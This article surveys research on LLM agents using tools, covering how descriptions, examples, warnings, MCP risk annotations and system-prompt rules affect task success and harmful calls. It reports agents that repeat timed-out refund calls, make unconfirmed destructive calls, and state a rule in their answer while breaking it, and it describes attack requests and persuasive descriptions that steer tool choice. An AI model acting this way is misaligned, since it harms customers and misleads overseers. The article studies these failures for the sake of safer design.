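Some recent models are much better at working out unfamiliar tools. The table shows how often selected models completed all five tasks in ScrambleToolBench. For the third column of results, the researchers also reassigned a quarter of the labels between tasks. For the last column, some calls timed out at random as well, and some tasks had to be finished within ten actions of a starting call.

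| Model | Ordinary names | Random labels | Labels also change | All difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 90% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 90% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60% | 35% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Average of 15 models | 93% | 32% | 23% | 3% |

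Each figure comes from only 20 episodes, but the improvement from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 5 is too large to be chance. Stronger models have appeared since these tests and may do even better when the difficulties are combined.

The successful models made up for missing names mainly by making more calls. Claude Sonnet 5 needed 25.6 actions on average to complete the five tasks with ordinary names, 115.8 with random labels, and 193.6 when the labels also changed. Toh and colleagues show that most of the extra search after a change was unnecessary. Each change moved seven of the 28 labels in a circle, so each of seven functions took another's label. An agent that finds the wrong function behind a label can try that function's previous label, and repeat this until it reaches the function it wants, which takes at most six extra calls.

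Each task requires four functions. If C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from *n*, the chance that at least one of the four has moved is 1 − C(21, 4) / C(28, 4), or about 71%. The expected number of extra calls is therefore

(1 − C(21, 4) / C(28, 4)) × 6 ≈ 4.25.

Gemini 3.1 Pro used 5.6 times as many and Claude Sonnet 5 used 7.5 times as many. Sonnet made fewer failed searches when given more time to reason, but it did not follow the shorter route more consistently. Unnecessary calls waste time and money, and if a tool can change things rather than only read data, each extra call is also another chance to do harm.

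GPT-5.4 scored far worse in this benchmark, but its failures would be safer in a live system because it ended every failed episode early, whereas Sonnet 5 almost always kept trying until it ran out of actions.

Newer models have not clearly overcome the other two weaknesses. GPT-6 Luna still did slightly worse with skills it had written without trials than with no skills. Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on a smaller set of search questions, and all four adopted plausible but false results about half the time. Even on questions they had answered correctly without search, they adopted false results in 33% to 40% of cases.

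An agent that is better at learning by trial and error can be more dangerous when the documentation omits a fact about safety. In the version of ScrambleToolBench with random timeouts, Claude Sonnet 5 immediately repeated 71.8% of the calls that timed out, while the weaker GPT-OSS 20B never did. Toh and colleagues count this persistence as a strength, which it is for functions that only look things up. But repeating a call to `issue_refund` pays the customer twice if the first call went through before the timeout. The timeout message may be identical in both cases, so the agent needs to know whether a call is idempotent before deciding whether to repeat it.

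## Does rewriting descriptions or adding examples make agents more reliable?

Agents cannot safely discover every missing fact, so an obvious remedy is to give them better descriptions and examples. Most experiments with this remedy measure whether agents complete more tasks or send more valid calls. Neither measure shows whether agents do less harm, since an agent can complete its task and still pay a customer twice.

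In 2023, developers usually taught language models to use new tools through demonstrations, which are worked examples of requests and the calls that answer them. Cheng-Yu Hsieh and colleagues compared demonstrations with documentation in *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models* (2023). On existing benchmarks, models with only documentation did about as well as models with demonstrations. On a new set of tasks with hundreds of tools, documentation alone was clearly better than demonstrations alone. A poor choice of demonstrations can also bias how a model uses a tool.

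Tool documentation can be too long as well as too short. In 2024, Siyu Yuan and colleagues published EasyTool, which uses a language model to condense each tool's documentation into a short instruction with a uniform layout. They reported better results with fewer tokens. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, retested EasyTool with GPT-4.1 on StableToolBench, a benchmark of requests that require web APIs, and found that it scored below the original descriptions. They attribute this to EasyTool's prompts, which its developers had tuned by hand for older models. But EasyTool still beat the original descriptions on a second benchmark, RestBench, so outdated prompts may not be the whole explanation.

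### A model trained to rewrite descriptions

Guo and colleagues at the software company Intuit give the example of a tool with the description "Fetches the year a particular scientific work was published." When a user asks about Newton's law of gravitation, the agent wrongly sends "Law of Universal Gravitation" as the title. If the description asks for the full title, the agent sends the title of Newton's book, the *Principia*, and gets the answer.

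Methods that learn by trial, such as DRAFT and Play2Prompt, can find such problems only by running every new tool many times. Guo and colleagues instead trained a small language model, which they call Trace-Free+, to rewrite a description after seeing only the tool's name, schema and existing description. They prepared its training data in four stages:

1. An agent called thousands of public web APIs to find out which ones worked, and recorded examples of successful calls. This left 5,576 tools, of which the researchers used 991 for training and kept the rest for testing.
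2. A language model picked three related tools at a time and wrote a realistic request that needed all three in order. This produced 2,189 requests.
3. An agent attempted the requests, and the researchers saved the execution traces of its successes and failures.
4. A language model rewrote each description twice. The first rewrite followed general guidelines, such as stating when to use the tool and what each parameter means. The second added rules drawn from the failed runs, such as accepted formats and undocumented preconditions.

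Trace-Free+ learned to produce the second rewrite. Its trace-based training examples contained the original description, the schema, and a summary of requests and errors from the traces. Its trace-free examples left out the summary. The most successful training order raised the share of trace-free examples from 10% in the first stage to 90% in the second, so the model could first learn how errors lead to a better description, then practise anticipating errors without seeing them. For example, after seeing several tools reject malformed IP addresses, it might learn to state the accepted formats whenever a schema contains `ip_address`.

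Guo and colleagues sort what the model learned into five patterns. The table shows how many descriptions of unseen media and finance tools contained each pattern.

| Pattern | Original | General guidelines only | Trace-Free+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to use the tool and when not to | 3.3% | 99.7% | 97.2% |
| Parameter values that must come from another tool | 0.3% | 32.0% | 30.0% |
| What the result contains or leaves out | 11.6% | 98.6% | 27.0% |
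| Valid values and formats for a parameter | 9.9% | 87.9% | 94.2% |
| Parameters that depend on one another | 0.3% | 8.5% | 17.1% |

These figures count statements and do not show whether the statements are true. The patterns concern choosing a tool, filling in its parameters and reading its result. They do not cover whether a change is reversible, whether a repeated call is safe, or who may authorise the action. The instructions for Trace-Free+ do not call for these facts either.

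The next table shows the share of requests GPT-4.1 completed with each kind of description. The two RestBench rows cover tools unlike those used in training, one set for a film database and the other for the music service Spotify.

| Test | Original | General guidelines only | Trace-Free+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableToolBench, several steps | 33.5% | 41.5% | 44.6% |
| StableToolBench, one step | 59.2% | 61.6% | 60.7% |
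| RestBench, films | 49.5% | 58.0% | 74.9% |
| RestBench, Spotify | 34.9% | 45.7% | 49.3% |

On multi-step requests, Trace-Free+ scored 11.1 percentage points higher than the original descriptions, but simple prompting with general guidelines achieved 8 points of that gain. On one-step requests, simple prompting scored slightly higher than Trace-Free+. The benefit of learning from traces also varied between tests. A version of the model trained without traces reached 44.1% on the multi-step requests, half a point below Trace-Free+, but it trailed by more on the film tools, where it scored 57.7%.

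Rewriting seems to help most when an agent has many tools to choose from. Guo and colleagues added up to 150 extra tools to each multi-step request, about 90% of them picked at random from unrelated categories. On average, Trace-Free+ raised the success rate by 60.89% relative to the original descriptions and reduced the loss caused by the extra tools by 29.23%. The gains were also large on RestBench, which offers 40 or 54 tools for every request. Trace-Free+ added only 0.3 to 2.4 points for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on BFCLv2, a function-calling benchmark whose two parts average 1.5 and 3 tools per request.

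Rewriting tool descriptions can also help more than training the agent. With a small Qwen model as the agent, success on RestBench started at 54.1%. It rose to 55.0% after training the agent on other tools, and to 62.1% when the original agent used rewritten descriptions. Doing both gave 62.9%. The trained agent had become used to one collection of tools, whereas a clear description helps with whatever tool it describes.

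However, these tests count a step as successful if the agent picks the right tool and the call runs without an error, so a refund of 40 cents would count as a success even if the shop owed the customer $40. The results are good evidence of fewer wrong choices and less interface misuse, but weak evidence about semantic misuse.

### What can a rewriter know from a schema?

A rewriter that sees only a schema can still add true facts from general knowledge. Guo and colleagues show this with Walk Score, a service that rates how walkable a place is. Its original description was only "Get Walk Score." The rewriter Trace-Free+ added that latitude must lie between −90 and 90 and longitude between −180 and 180, which are the limits for any location on Earth.

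Other additions depend on how the server works. The original description of the `address` parameter is "The URL encoded address", meaning that the caller should replace spaces and other special characters with codes. Trace-Free+ wrote instead that the address must not be encoded. This may be right, because the software that sends an agent's request often encodes the address anyway, and encoding it twice would corrupt it. But the schema doesn't show which instruction is correct. For a tool that lists a video game player's trophies, Trace-Free+ wrote that the server rejects any `limit` above 100, while the original text mentions only a default of 50.

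Guo and colleagues present these as correct inferences but do not report checking them against the servers. They acknowledge that the model may invent constraints, such as a range the server does not enforce, and that they have not measured how often this happens. An invented upper limit does little damage, since the agent just requests fewer results than it could, but an invented unit for a payment could make the agent pay too much.

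More training cannot remove this problem. If two tools look identical to the rewriter but differ in a fact it cannot see, it has no basis for describing them differently, and any definite statement about that fact will be false for at least one of them. Suppose that 70% of refund functions with a schema like that of `issue_refund` count in cents and the rest in dollars. A rewriter that learns this and always writes "in cents" will mislead the agent about 30% of these tools, and the agent cannot tell which ones. It would be safer to write that the unit is unknown. Under the Trace-Free+ instructions, the model must describe each parameter's meaning and constraints but need not mark its guesses.

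The schemas in this study already contained some knowledge from trial calls. Guo and colleagues found that some of StableToolBench's schemas did not match the servers, so before the experiment they had an agent call the tools and correct missing parameters and wrong types. Every method used the corrected schemas, so the comparison was fair, but a company that has not checked its schemas would give the rewriter less accurate information.

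### Repairing descriptions with evidence from real runs

Hasan and colleagues gave their rewriter, GPT-4.1 mini, more information. It first improved the descriptions of 202 tools according to the researchers' six-component rubric. The researchers then ran each tool on at least one task that should succeed and one that should fail or return nothing. They found, for instance, that a tool for historical share prices returns nothing if the start and end dates are the same. GPT-4.1 mini used the logs from these runs to write examples and complete the description of each tool's limitations.

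The repaired descriptions scored close to 5 on the rubric, up from between 1 and 2. The increase was almost inevitable because GPT-4.1 mini had written them to fit the rubric and was also one of the three judges. A more informative test measured whether agents did better on MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks in six areas such as finance, maps and web search.

| Model | Success, original | Success, repaired | Steps per task, original | Steps per task, repaired |
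|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.24 | 8.08 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.78 | 14.06 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.33 | 14.79 |
| Qwen3-Next | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.46 | 6.97 |

The median gain in success across the four models was 5.85 percentage points, and the median increase in steps was 67.46%. In one task that used Google Maps, Qwen3-Next took 19 steps instead of 9 and passed 10 of the task's 11 checks instead of 8, but still failed the task. The step count does not distinguish useful verification from aimless calls, so it cannot show whether the longer runs were more careful.

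For three of the models, the results with the original descriptions came from an earlier study. Hasan and colleagues ran only Qwen3-Next under both conditions, so its figures are the most trustworthy. With the repaired descriptions, it solved 49 tasks instead of 36, a statistically significant improvement, even though those descriptions left out examples and parameter explanations to save space. It also took fewer steps on average, yet the study reports that about 74% of its tasks took more steps than before. Both can be true only if the other quarter took at least 12 fewer steps on average, so it is unclear whether repair shortened this model's runs.

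Success rates fell in four of the 24 combinations of model and task area (16.67%). Two of these were in web search, where the researchers had also switched to a different search server, so the descriptions may not have caused those declines. The comparison for GLM-4.5 is also incomplete because the researchers could not run the model on the repository tasks with repaired descriptions.

Hasan and colleagues tested which parts of a description mattered by removing components in five combinations of model and task area. No selection of components was best in all five. On finance tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 16 of 40 tasks with the original descriptions, 23 with every repaired component, and 27 with only the purpose and usage guidance. The guidance for the share-price tool advised setting the end date one day later than expected. An agent that lacks this tacit knowledge can receive prices for the wrong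 days without any error. The repaired limitations for the same tool were less helpful because they included sentences like "this contradiction requires disambiguation before relying on intraday availability", which alerts an agent to a problem without resolving it.

These results suggest that specific facts help more than completeness, although with 40 tasks the difference between 23 and 27 could be due to chance. The experiment also does not separate the effect of rewording from that of new information. A third condition, with GPT-4.1 mini's first rewrites but no facts from the researchers' runs, would be needed to show how much the runs contributed.

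A developer can also revise a tool's description in response to a mistake that agents keep making. Anthropic noticed that Claude was needlessly adding "2025" to its web searches, which made the results worse, and fixed this by improving the tool's description. Someone reading the old description might not have seen a problem.

### Do examples help?

Removing the examples from the repaired descriptions made no statistically significant difference. In the five combinations Hasan and colleagues tested, the published rates correspond to 57 of 192 tasks solved with examples and 52 without. A difference this small could be chance, but a test of this size could also miss a real benefit of a few percentage points.

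By contrast, Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, a post from November 2025, reports that examples raised accuracy from 72% to 90% on "complex parameter handling" in internal tests. The post does not give the number of tools, the tasks or the models tested. It illustrates the purpose of the examples with `create_ticket`, a function for reporting problems to a support team. The schema accepts any text as the due date or the reporter's ID, and requires only the title. An agent cannot tell from the schema how to write a date, what an ID looks like, or when to notify a manager.

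Three sample calls answer these questions by showing conventions that would be tedious to describe. The first, a report of a critical fault on a live website, includes full contact details, a date in the form 2024-11-06, and an instruction to notify a manager. The second, a feature request, includes only the reporter's name and an ID in the form `USR-67890`. The third, a request to update some documentation, has only a title.

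The two results are compatible if examples help with only a minority of calls. Anthropic tested complex parameters and advises developers that examples are less useful for tools with one obvious parameter. Hasan and colleagues measured whether agents completed whole tasks, which can fail for many other reasons. Suppose that 15% of tasks depend on getting a complex parameter right, and that examples raise the success rate on those tasks by 18 points. Overall success then rises by

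0.15 × 18 = 2.7 percentage points,

which is about the difference between 57 and 52 tasks out of 192. The 15% is only an illustration, but it shows that a large effect on some calls can almost disappear in an average over whole tasks.

The examples also differed in kind. Anthropic's are sample inputs that a developer chooses to illustrate conventions, and they go in a separate field of the tool's definition. Hasan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write theirs from logs of successful and failed calls, and added them to a long description that already explained the parameters. An example of a date format adds nothing new if the description already explains that format. Hasan and colleagues also tested different models, none of which was Claude.

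Anthropic's advice has moved towards examples. In an earlier guide, *Choosing a model*, the company called examples less important than a clear and comprehensive explanation. In its newer guide, *Define tools*, it still puts descriptions first but suggests sample inputs for tools with nested or format-sensitive parameters.

An example can mislead if it lacks context. Suppose the shop adds the sample input `{"order_id": "A-1042", "amount": 4000}` to its refund tool. An agent that assumes the amount is in dollars will read this as a $4,000 refund, and the example will seem to confirm that whole-dollar amounts are normal. The sample is useful only if it comes with the matching request, such as one for a $40 refund, which shows that the amount is in cents.

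### When more text does not help

Anthropic gives the example of five servers whose 58 tools use about 55,000 tokens of the model's context before a conversation begins. Its solution is a search tool that loads a description only when the agent looks for it. In internal tests with large collections of tools, this raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. The descriptions stayed the same, so the improvement came from leaving irrelevant ones out of the context. With such a search, a developer can write a long description of a dangerous tool without using up context in tasks that don't need it.

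Studies of coding agents have tested the effect of extra text more thoroughly. Many software projects contain a file called AGENTS.md, which gives agents an overview of the code, the commands for running tests and the project's conventions. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four coding agents on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from less familiar ones. The agents attempted the tasks without such a file and with one generated by a language model. In the less familiar projects, they also attempted them with the file the developers had written.

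Generated files lowered the success rate by an average of 0.5 points on the well-known projects and 2 points on the others, but neither drop was statistically significant. They raised costs by 20% and 23%, respectively. The developers' own files raised the success rate by 2.4 points, which could also be due to chance, but they did significantly better than the generated files. The agents generally followed the instructions in the files, which led them to explore and test more. Overviews of the code did not help. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that developers include only requirements missing from the project's README.

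Generated files may not have helped coding agents because the model writing them works from code that the agent can read for itself, whereas a developer may know things that are not in the code. An agent usually cannot see a tool's code, so even a plain summary of what the code does may be new to it. This could be why rewriting descriptions helped in the experiments with tools.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested two newer agents on 17 tasks from three projects, though only one agent attempted two of the tasks. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of attempts without a context file and 55.6% with the full file in its prompt. Codex succeeded in 58.8% without the file and 56.9% with it. Khatri found programming mistakes in the near misses rather than missing facts. But with so few tasks, the experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting a true difference of 30 percentage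 points.

One result from this study is more relevant to operational knowledge. In one project, the file warned that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the warning, 2.44 times with the file in its prompt, and 1.67 times with the same text in a separate document it could open. Attempts also took about 24% less time. Khatri noticed this pattern only afterwards, in a handful of tasks, so it needs a proper test. But it shows how one stated fact might change what an agent does without changing whether it succeeds. A note that prevents needless deletions could also be valuable even if it never raised a success rate.

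### Wording that sells a tool

Faghih and colleagues found that the wording of a tool's description alone can change how often an agent calls the tool. With the right edits to its description, a tool received more than ten times as many calls from GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B as it did with the original. One effective edit was to assert that the tool was the best one for the job.

This matters for anyone who improves descriptions by trying different versions and keeping the one with the best score. The chance that a step succeeds can be written as

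*P*(success) = *P*(right tool) × *P*(right arguments | right tool).

Persuasive wording can make an agent choose a tool more often, but it doesn't help the agent use the tool correctly. Suppose an agent picks the refund tool in 60% of the cases where it should and gets the amount right in half of those, so it succeeds 30% of the time. If a more assertive description raises the 60% to 90%, the success rate rises from 30% to 45%, but so does the share of cases in which the agent sends a wrong amount. A description that stated the unit would have raised the success rate while reducing the number of wrong payments.

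Many of the experiments on rewriting descriptions report only a combined result for choosing a tool and using it. Their gains may therefore come largely from agents choosing tools better, especially when there are many. That is useful, since choosing the wrong tool can also do harm, but it is not evidence that agents use the chosen tool more safely.

### The refund description, rewritten

The shop's description of `issue_refund` was "Refunds an order." Here is a version that contains what its developers and managers know:

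> Refunds the customer for one order. `amount` is in cents, so a $40.00 refund is 4000. Every call makes a new payment, even if an identical call has already succeeded. If a call times out, do not repeat it. Ask the payments team whether the refund went through. Nobody can reverse a refund. A manager must approve any refund above $200.00 before you make the call. The tool does not check for this approval.

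The table shows where each statement could have come from.

| Statement | Possible source |
|---|---|
| The tool pays money back for one order. | The old description and the schema |
| The amount is in cents. | A developer, the code, or a test payment whose size someone checks |
| Every call makes a new payment. | A developer, the code, or two identical calls in a test account |
| The payments team can find out what happened after a timeout. | Someone who knows how the company works |
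| Nobody can reverse a refund. | Someone who knows the payment provider's rules |
| Refunds above $200 need a manager's approval. | A manager or a written policy |
| The tool does not check for approval. | The code, or a call for 20,001 cents in a test account |

A rewriter that saw only the schema could have written the first statement, but it would have had to guess at the others. A guess such as "a positive amount in dollars, for example 40.00" would fit the schema even if it were wrong.

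Tests could reveal three of the remaining six statements, but only if the tester compares the amount sent with the amount received, repeats a call that has already worked, and deliberately exceeds the approval limit. A single successful refund reveals none of the three. The other three statements depend on people and organisations outside the software, so test calls can't reveal them.

If the shop had bought the tool from another company, the shop itself would have to add its approval rule and the role of its payments team to the description. Hasan and colleagues built a program for their experiments that can do this by replacing a tool's description on the user's side before the model sees it, without changing the server's code. The shop would then have to keep its own text up to date. If the vendor later changed the tool so that a repeated call no longer paid twice, or so that it counted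 in dollars, the agent would still read the old description.

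## Do warnings, risk labels and stated rules reduce harmful calls?

Under the rewritten refund description, the agent must not repeat a call after a timeout and must get a manager's approval for refunds above $200. These rules don't help the agent issue refunds, and an agent that follows them will sometimes end its run without paying the customer. A benchmark that checks only whether the customer got the money would count that as a failure. A test of whether such rules are worth adding therefore has to count harmful calls directly.

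### Task success and harm

In *Callability Is Not Operability*, Wang (2026) gives every run two scores. The goal score is 1 if the outside system ends in the state the user asked for. The correctness score is 1 if the task's policy accepts the outcome and the agent broke no safety condition. Suppose a shop owes a customer $300 and no manager is available. An agent that pays without a manager's approval reaches the goal but acts incorrectly, while an agent that passes the request to a manager and stops acts correctly but misses the goal. A benchmark with only the goal score would rank the agent that paid higher.

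Safer calls do not always add up to safer runs either. Suppose every call has the same independent chance *p* of doing harm. A run of *n* calls then does harm with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Researchers should count harmful runs as well as harmful calls, because a better description can lower the risk of each call but lead the agent to make more calls. If each call has a 0.2% risk of harm and the agent makes 6 calls per run, about 1.2% of runs do harm. If a better description cuts the risk to 0.15% but the agent now makes 10 calls, about 1.5% of runs do harm. The risk per call would have to fall by 40%, to 0.12%, to offset the extra calls. Such an increase in calls is realistic, since the number of steps rose by a median of 67% when Hasan and colleagues repaired descriptions. This calculation is crude because calls that only read data add little risk.

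Training can make an agent both more successful and more harmful. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a simulated world in which every tool has a declared effect. They call a tool destructive if its effect can't be undone, because it deletes data, reaches other people or moves money. The agent must propose a destructive call and wait for the user to confirm it. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on office tasks such as scheduling meetings, then tested it on 547 tasks in an online shop with tools it had never seen.

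| Version of the model | Tasks completed | Unconfirmed destructive calls |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.4% | 7 |
| Trained on office tasks | 82.6% | 24 |
| Trained on office tasks and on declining when no tool fits | 73.9% | 64 |
| Trained on office tasks, then on pairs of good and bad actions | 67.1% | 5 |

Training on office tasks made the model better at shopping tasks, but the trained model also made more than three times as many payments, cancellations and refunds without asking for confirmation. The benchmark counts a task with such a call as a failure, so the gains on other tasks must have outweighed these failures. The version with the fewest unconfirmed calls completed the fewest tasks. Choosing among the four versions by success rate alone would have selected one that made many more unconfirmed calls than the original.

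### Warnings in tool descriptions

To isolate the effect of a warning, researchers have to change only the tool description and keep the tools, tasks, model and system prompt the same. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, but uses hostile requests. One tool in the study has the description "Convert a webpage to markdown". An attacker can give it the address of a private page on the server's own network, and a badly written server will fetch that page. The researchers wrote 792 requests designed to exploit flaws of this general kind, where a tool passes user input to a sensitive operation without proper checks. The table shows how many requests succeeded at least once.

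| Warning in the description | Successful requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 506 | 63.9% |
| A general statement about such flaws | 225 | 28.4% |
| A warning about the wrong flaw | 101 | 12.8% |
| A warning about the likely flaw | 72 | 9.1% |

The effects are large, so the text of a tool description can clearly change which calls a model makes. The most effective warnings stated what sensitive operation the tool could perform, which parameters might carry untrusted input, which requests to reject and what to check before a call.

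However, a warning about the wrong flaw worked nearly as well as one about the likely flaw. This suggests that much of the benefit came from making GPT-4o more suspicious in general, and less of it from the facts in the warning. All 792 requests were attacks, so an agent that refused every one would have had a perfect score. The figures therefore don't show how often the same warnings would make an agent refuse an honest customer.

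Checking each call just before it was made reduced successful attacks more than any of the warnings did. When Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o reconsider each planned call against the user's request, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 63.9% to 3.2%, even with no warning in the description. When they added the most accurate warning, only one attack in 792 succeeded. Gorski and colleagues' warnings to programmers had a similar advantage because they appeared just after the programmer made the mistake.

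Accidents are harder to prevent with warnings because nothing about the request looks suspicious. For example, if a refund call times out, a warning that a second call will issue another refund can help only if the agent recalls it then and judges that it applies.

Models sometimes ignore even explicit warnings. Liu, Cui and Zhang (2025), in *RRTL*, gave seven reasoning models 55 requests. Each request came with several tools, and the description of at least one plainly stated a safety concern. OpenAI's o1-preview failed to avoid the hazardous tools on 3.6% of the requests, DeepSeek-R1 on 50.9% and QwQ-32B on 61.8%, so the same warning can have very different results in different models. The study had no comparison in which the same tools lacked warnings, so its figures can't show how much the warnings helped. All seven models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

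Kovalenko and Redchych tested labels on ordinary tasks. They added each tool's effect, and whether repeating a call was safe, to its description and trained a new version of their model on these descriptions. It made 19 unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop, and the version trained without labels made 24, a difference that was not statistically significant. The share of purchase tasks completed properly, with a confirmation before paying, rose from 32% to 50%. The original model, which saw no labels, made only 7 unconfirmed calls. The researchers had also renamed the office tools in a third of the training examples from their simulated world, so that the model would not associate asking with particular names. Any improvement could therefore have come from the labels, the new names or both.

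Wang's experiments produced much larger effects on ordinary tasks. With the same tasks, models and faults, interfaces with fuller information about effects reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points and unsafe changes by 50.0. But these interfaces also had guarantees enforced by software, which could, for example, detect a repeated request and block it. That protection did not depend on the agent reading or obeying anything, so the results do not measure the value of a written warning.

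The format of a warning may matter too. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot but only 3% when the same requests came with an agent's instructions and tools. They traced much of the drop to the machine-readable format of the tool definitions. When they rewrote the definitions as plain text with the same meaning, the model's internal signals separated harmful from harmless requests more clearly. The study concerns malicious requests, so it is only weak evidence that a model might give a sentence less weight in a schema than elsewhere.

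None of these experiments isolates the effect of a warning in a description on ordinary tasks. The tests with hostile requests show that wording can matter a great deal, but the test on ordinary shop tasks was too small to detect a modest benefit.

### Rules in the system prompt

Researchers studying written rules have mostly changed the system prompt rather than the tool descriptions. Three benchmarks from 2023 and 2024 established this approach.

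ToolEmu, by Yangjun Ruan and colleagues, uses a language model to simulate the tools, so that an agent can make a disastrous call without real consequences. Adding safety requirements to the prompt made GPT-4 safer, but it still failed in a substantial share of cases. A second language model rated safety, and it agreed only moderately with human judges. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) gives the agreement as 0.478, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

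In tau-bench, which the software company Sierra published in 2024, an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline and has to follow a written policy. Removing the policy from the prompt reduced GPT-4o's success rate sharply on the airline tasks but only slightly on the shop tasks. The airline's rules were more complicated and harder to guess, while a model could infer many of the shop's rules from common sense. This is good evidence that agents use written rules they couldn't have worked out themselves. But it doesn't show how many harmful calls the policy prevents, because an agent fails a task if the database ends in the wrong state, whether it made a forbidden change or wrongly turned a customer away.

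Agent-SafetyBench, from late 2024, tests agents in 349 simulated environments. Its developers added defence prompts with instructions for avoiding typical failures, and concluded that such prompts alone might not be enough to make agents safe.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) reports that a prompt with explicit safety reminders led to fewer unsafe actions than one that encouraged trust, for most models and most kinds of risk. The Claude models improved little because they rarely acted unsafely to begin with. Some of the difference may be due to the trust-encouraging prompt increasing unsafe actions, rather than the reminders reducing them.

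Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in fields such as finance and medicine. Each model received requests designed to trick it into opening records it should not open, under three system prompts. One was neutral, one told the agent to verify that an action was authorised before calling any tool, and one told it to use tools proactively. Across the three prompts, the share of runs without a forbidden call varied by 21 percentage points for the least affected model and 57 for the most affected. These ranges include the effect of the prompt that encouraged tool use, so they probably overstate the benefit of the safety wording over the neutral wording.

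Even with the safety wording, in 219 runs the agent made the forbidden calls but refused the request in its written answer. In one example, a model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols while it was querying clinical records and exporting a document. An agent can therefore know a rule, state it and break it in the same run. PocketOS's agent did much the same when it broke a rule against guessing and then quoted that rule.

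A general rule also works only if the agent recognises the cases it covers. The system prompt in Kovalenko and Redchych's experiments required the model to confirm before any irreversible action. On 498 office tasks, the original Qwen3-4B still made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls. It asked before about two thirds of deletions but rarely before sending an email. With the same rule, the model made only 7 such calls in the shop. It evidently treated paying and deleting as irreversible more readily than sending a message, although sending an email is also irreversible.

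A risk label could save the agent from having to work out whether the rule applies to a tool, for example by stating in the description of `send_email` that sending is irreversible. To test this, researchers would have to try the rule and the label separately and together, because a label may do little without a rule that tells the agent how to respond. Cartagena and Teixeira leave the effect of safety metadata to future work.

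The question still matters as agents become more capable. Kovalenko and Redchych cite ClawsBench, a 2026 benchmark with mock email, calendar and document services, in which agents took unsafe actions in 7% to 33% of runs even with full scaffolding (the software and instructions around the model).

### MCP's four annotations

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has had four yes-or-no risk labels since March 2025. The table lists each label, its cautious default and the ways an application might respond, based on MCP's March 2026 account.

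| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing. | false | Skip the confirmation if true. |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy or overwrite something, not only add to it. | true | Warn the user if true. |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect. | false | Retry after a failure if true. |
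| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties or systems. | true | Treat its output with suspicion if true. |

The specification calls these labels hints because nothing guarantees that they are true. A malicious server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. During discussion of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the creators of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), asked how an application could use a flag it could not trust. As a compromise, servers can provide the labels, but applications must distrust them unless they trust the server. *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of MCP's reference documentation for developers, has a stricter rule that applications should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

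This rule addresses servers with deliberately false labels, but an honest developer can also get a label wrong. Even at a trusted company, developers may not have considered every tool carefully.

#### How often are they present?

Estimates vary with which servers were sampled. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) queried every remote server they could reach in the official MCP registry for *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*. Afsar (2026) drew a random sample of servers that users install on their own computers for *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*. Shi and colleagues examined 100 servers from GitHub, starting with the most popular.

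| Sample | Tools | At least one annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Remote servers (Trofimov and Novikov) | 98,291 | 74.0% |
| The same without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 52.8% |
| Locally installed servers (Afsar) | 2,766 | 41.2% |
| Popular GitHub servers (Shi and colleagues) | 1,856 | 17.5% |

One publisher accounts for 45% of the tools in the largest sample and fills in all four annotation fields on every one. Developers seem to decide once per server whether to annotate its tools. In Afsar's sample, 72 servers had annotations on all their tools, 122 had none, and no server had them on only some.

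Few of these labels are warnings. Trofimov and Novikov found a value for `destructiveHint` on 65.8% of tools, but the field has no meaning for tools marked as read-only. After removing those, 12.9% of tools had a meaningful value, and 3.1% were marked as potentially destructive.

#### How often are they correct?

In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on whether labels are accurate by comparing them with the code in 1,000 repositories sampled from the official registry. They counted a tool as destructive if some call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. An estimated 70% of destructive tools had neither a warning label nor a confirmation step on the server, and 20% had only the label. The 20% estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval about 6% to 44%).

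In the sample that the researchers selected for detailed study, about 5% of destructive tools were wrongly labelled read-only or non-destructive and had no confirmation on the server. The share rises to at least 10.6% with an estimate for the destructive tools that the selection method missed.

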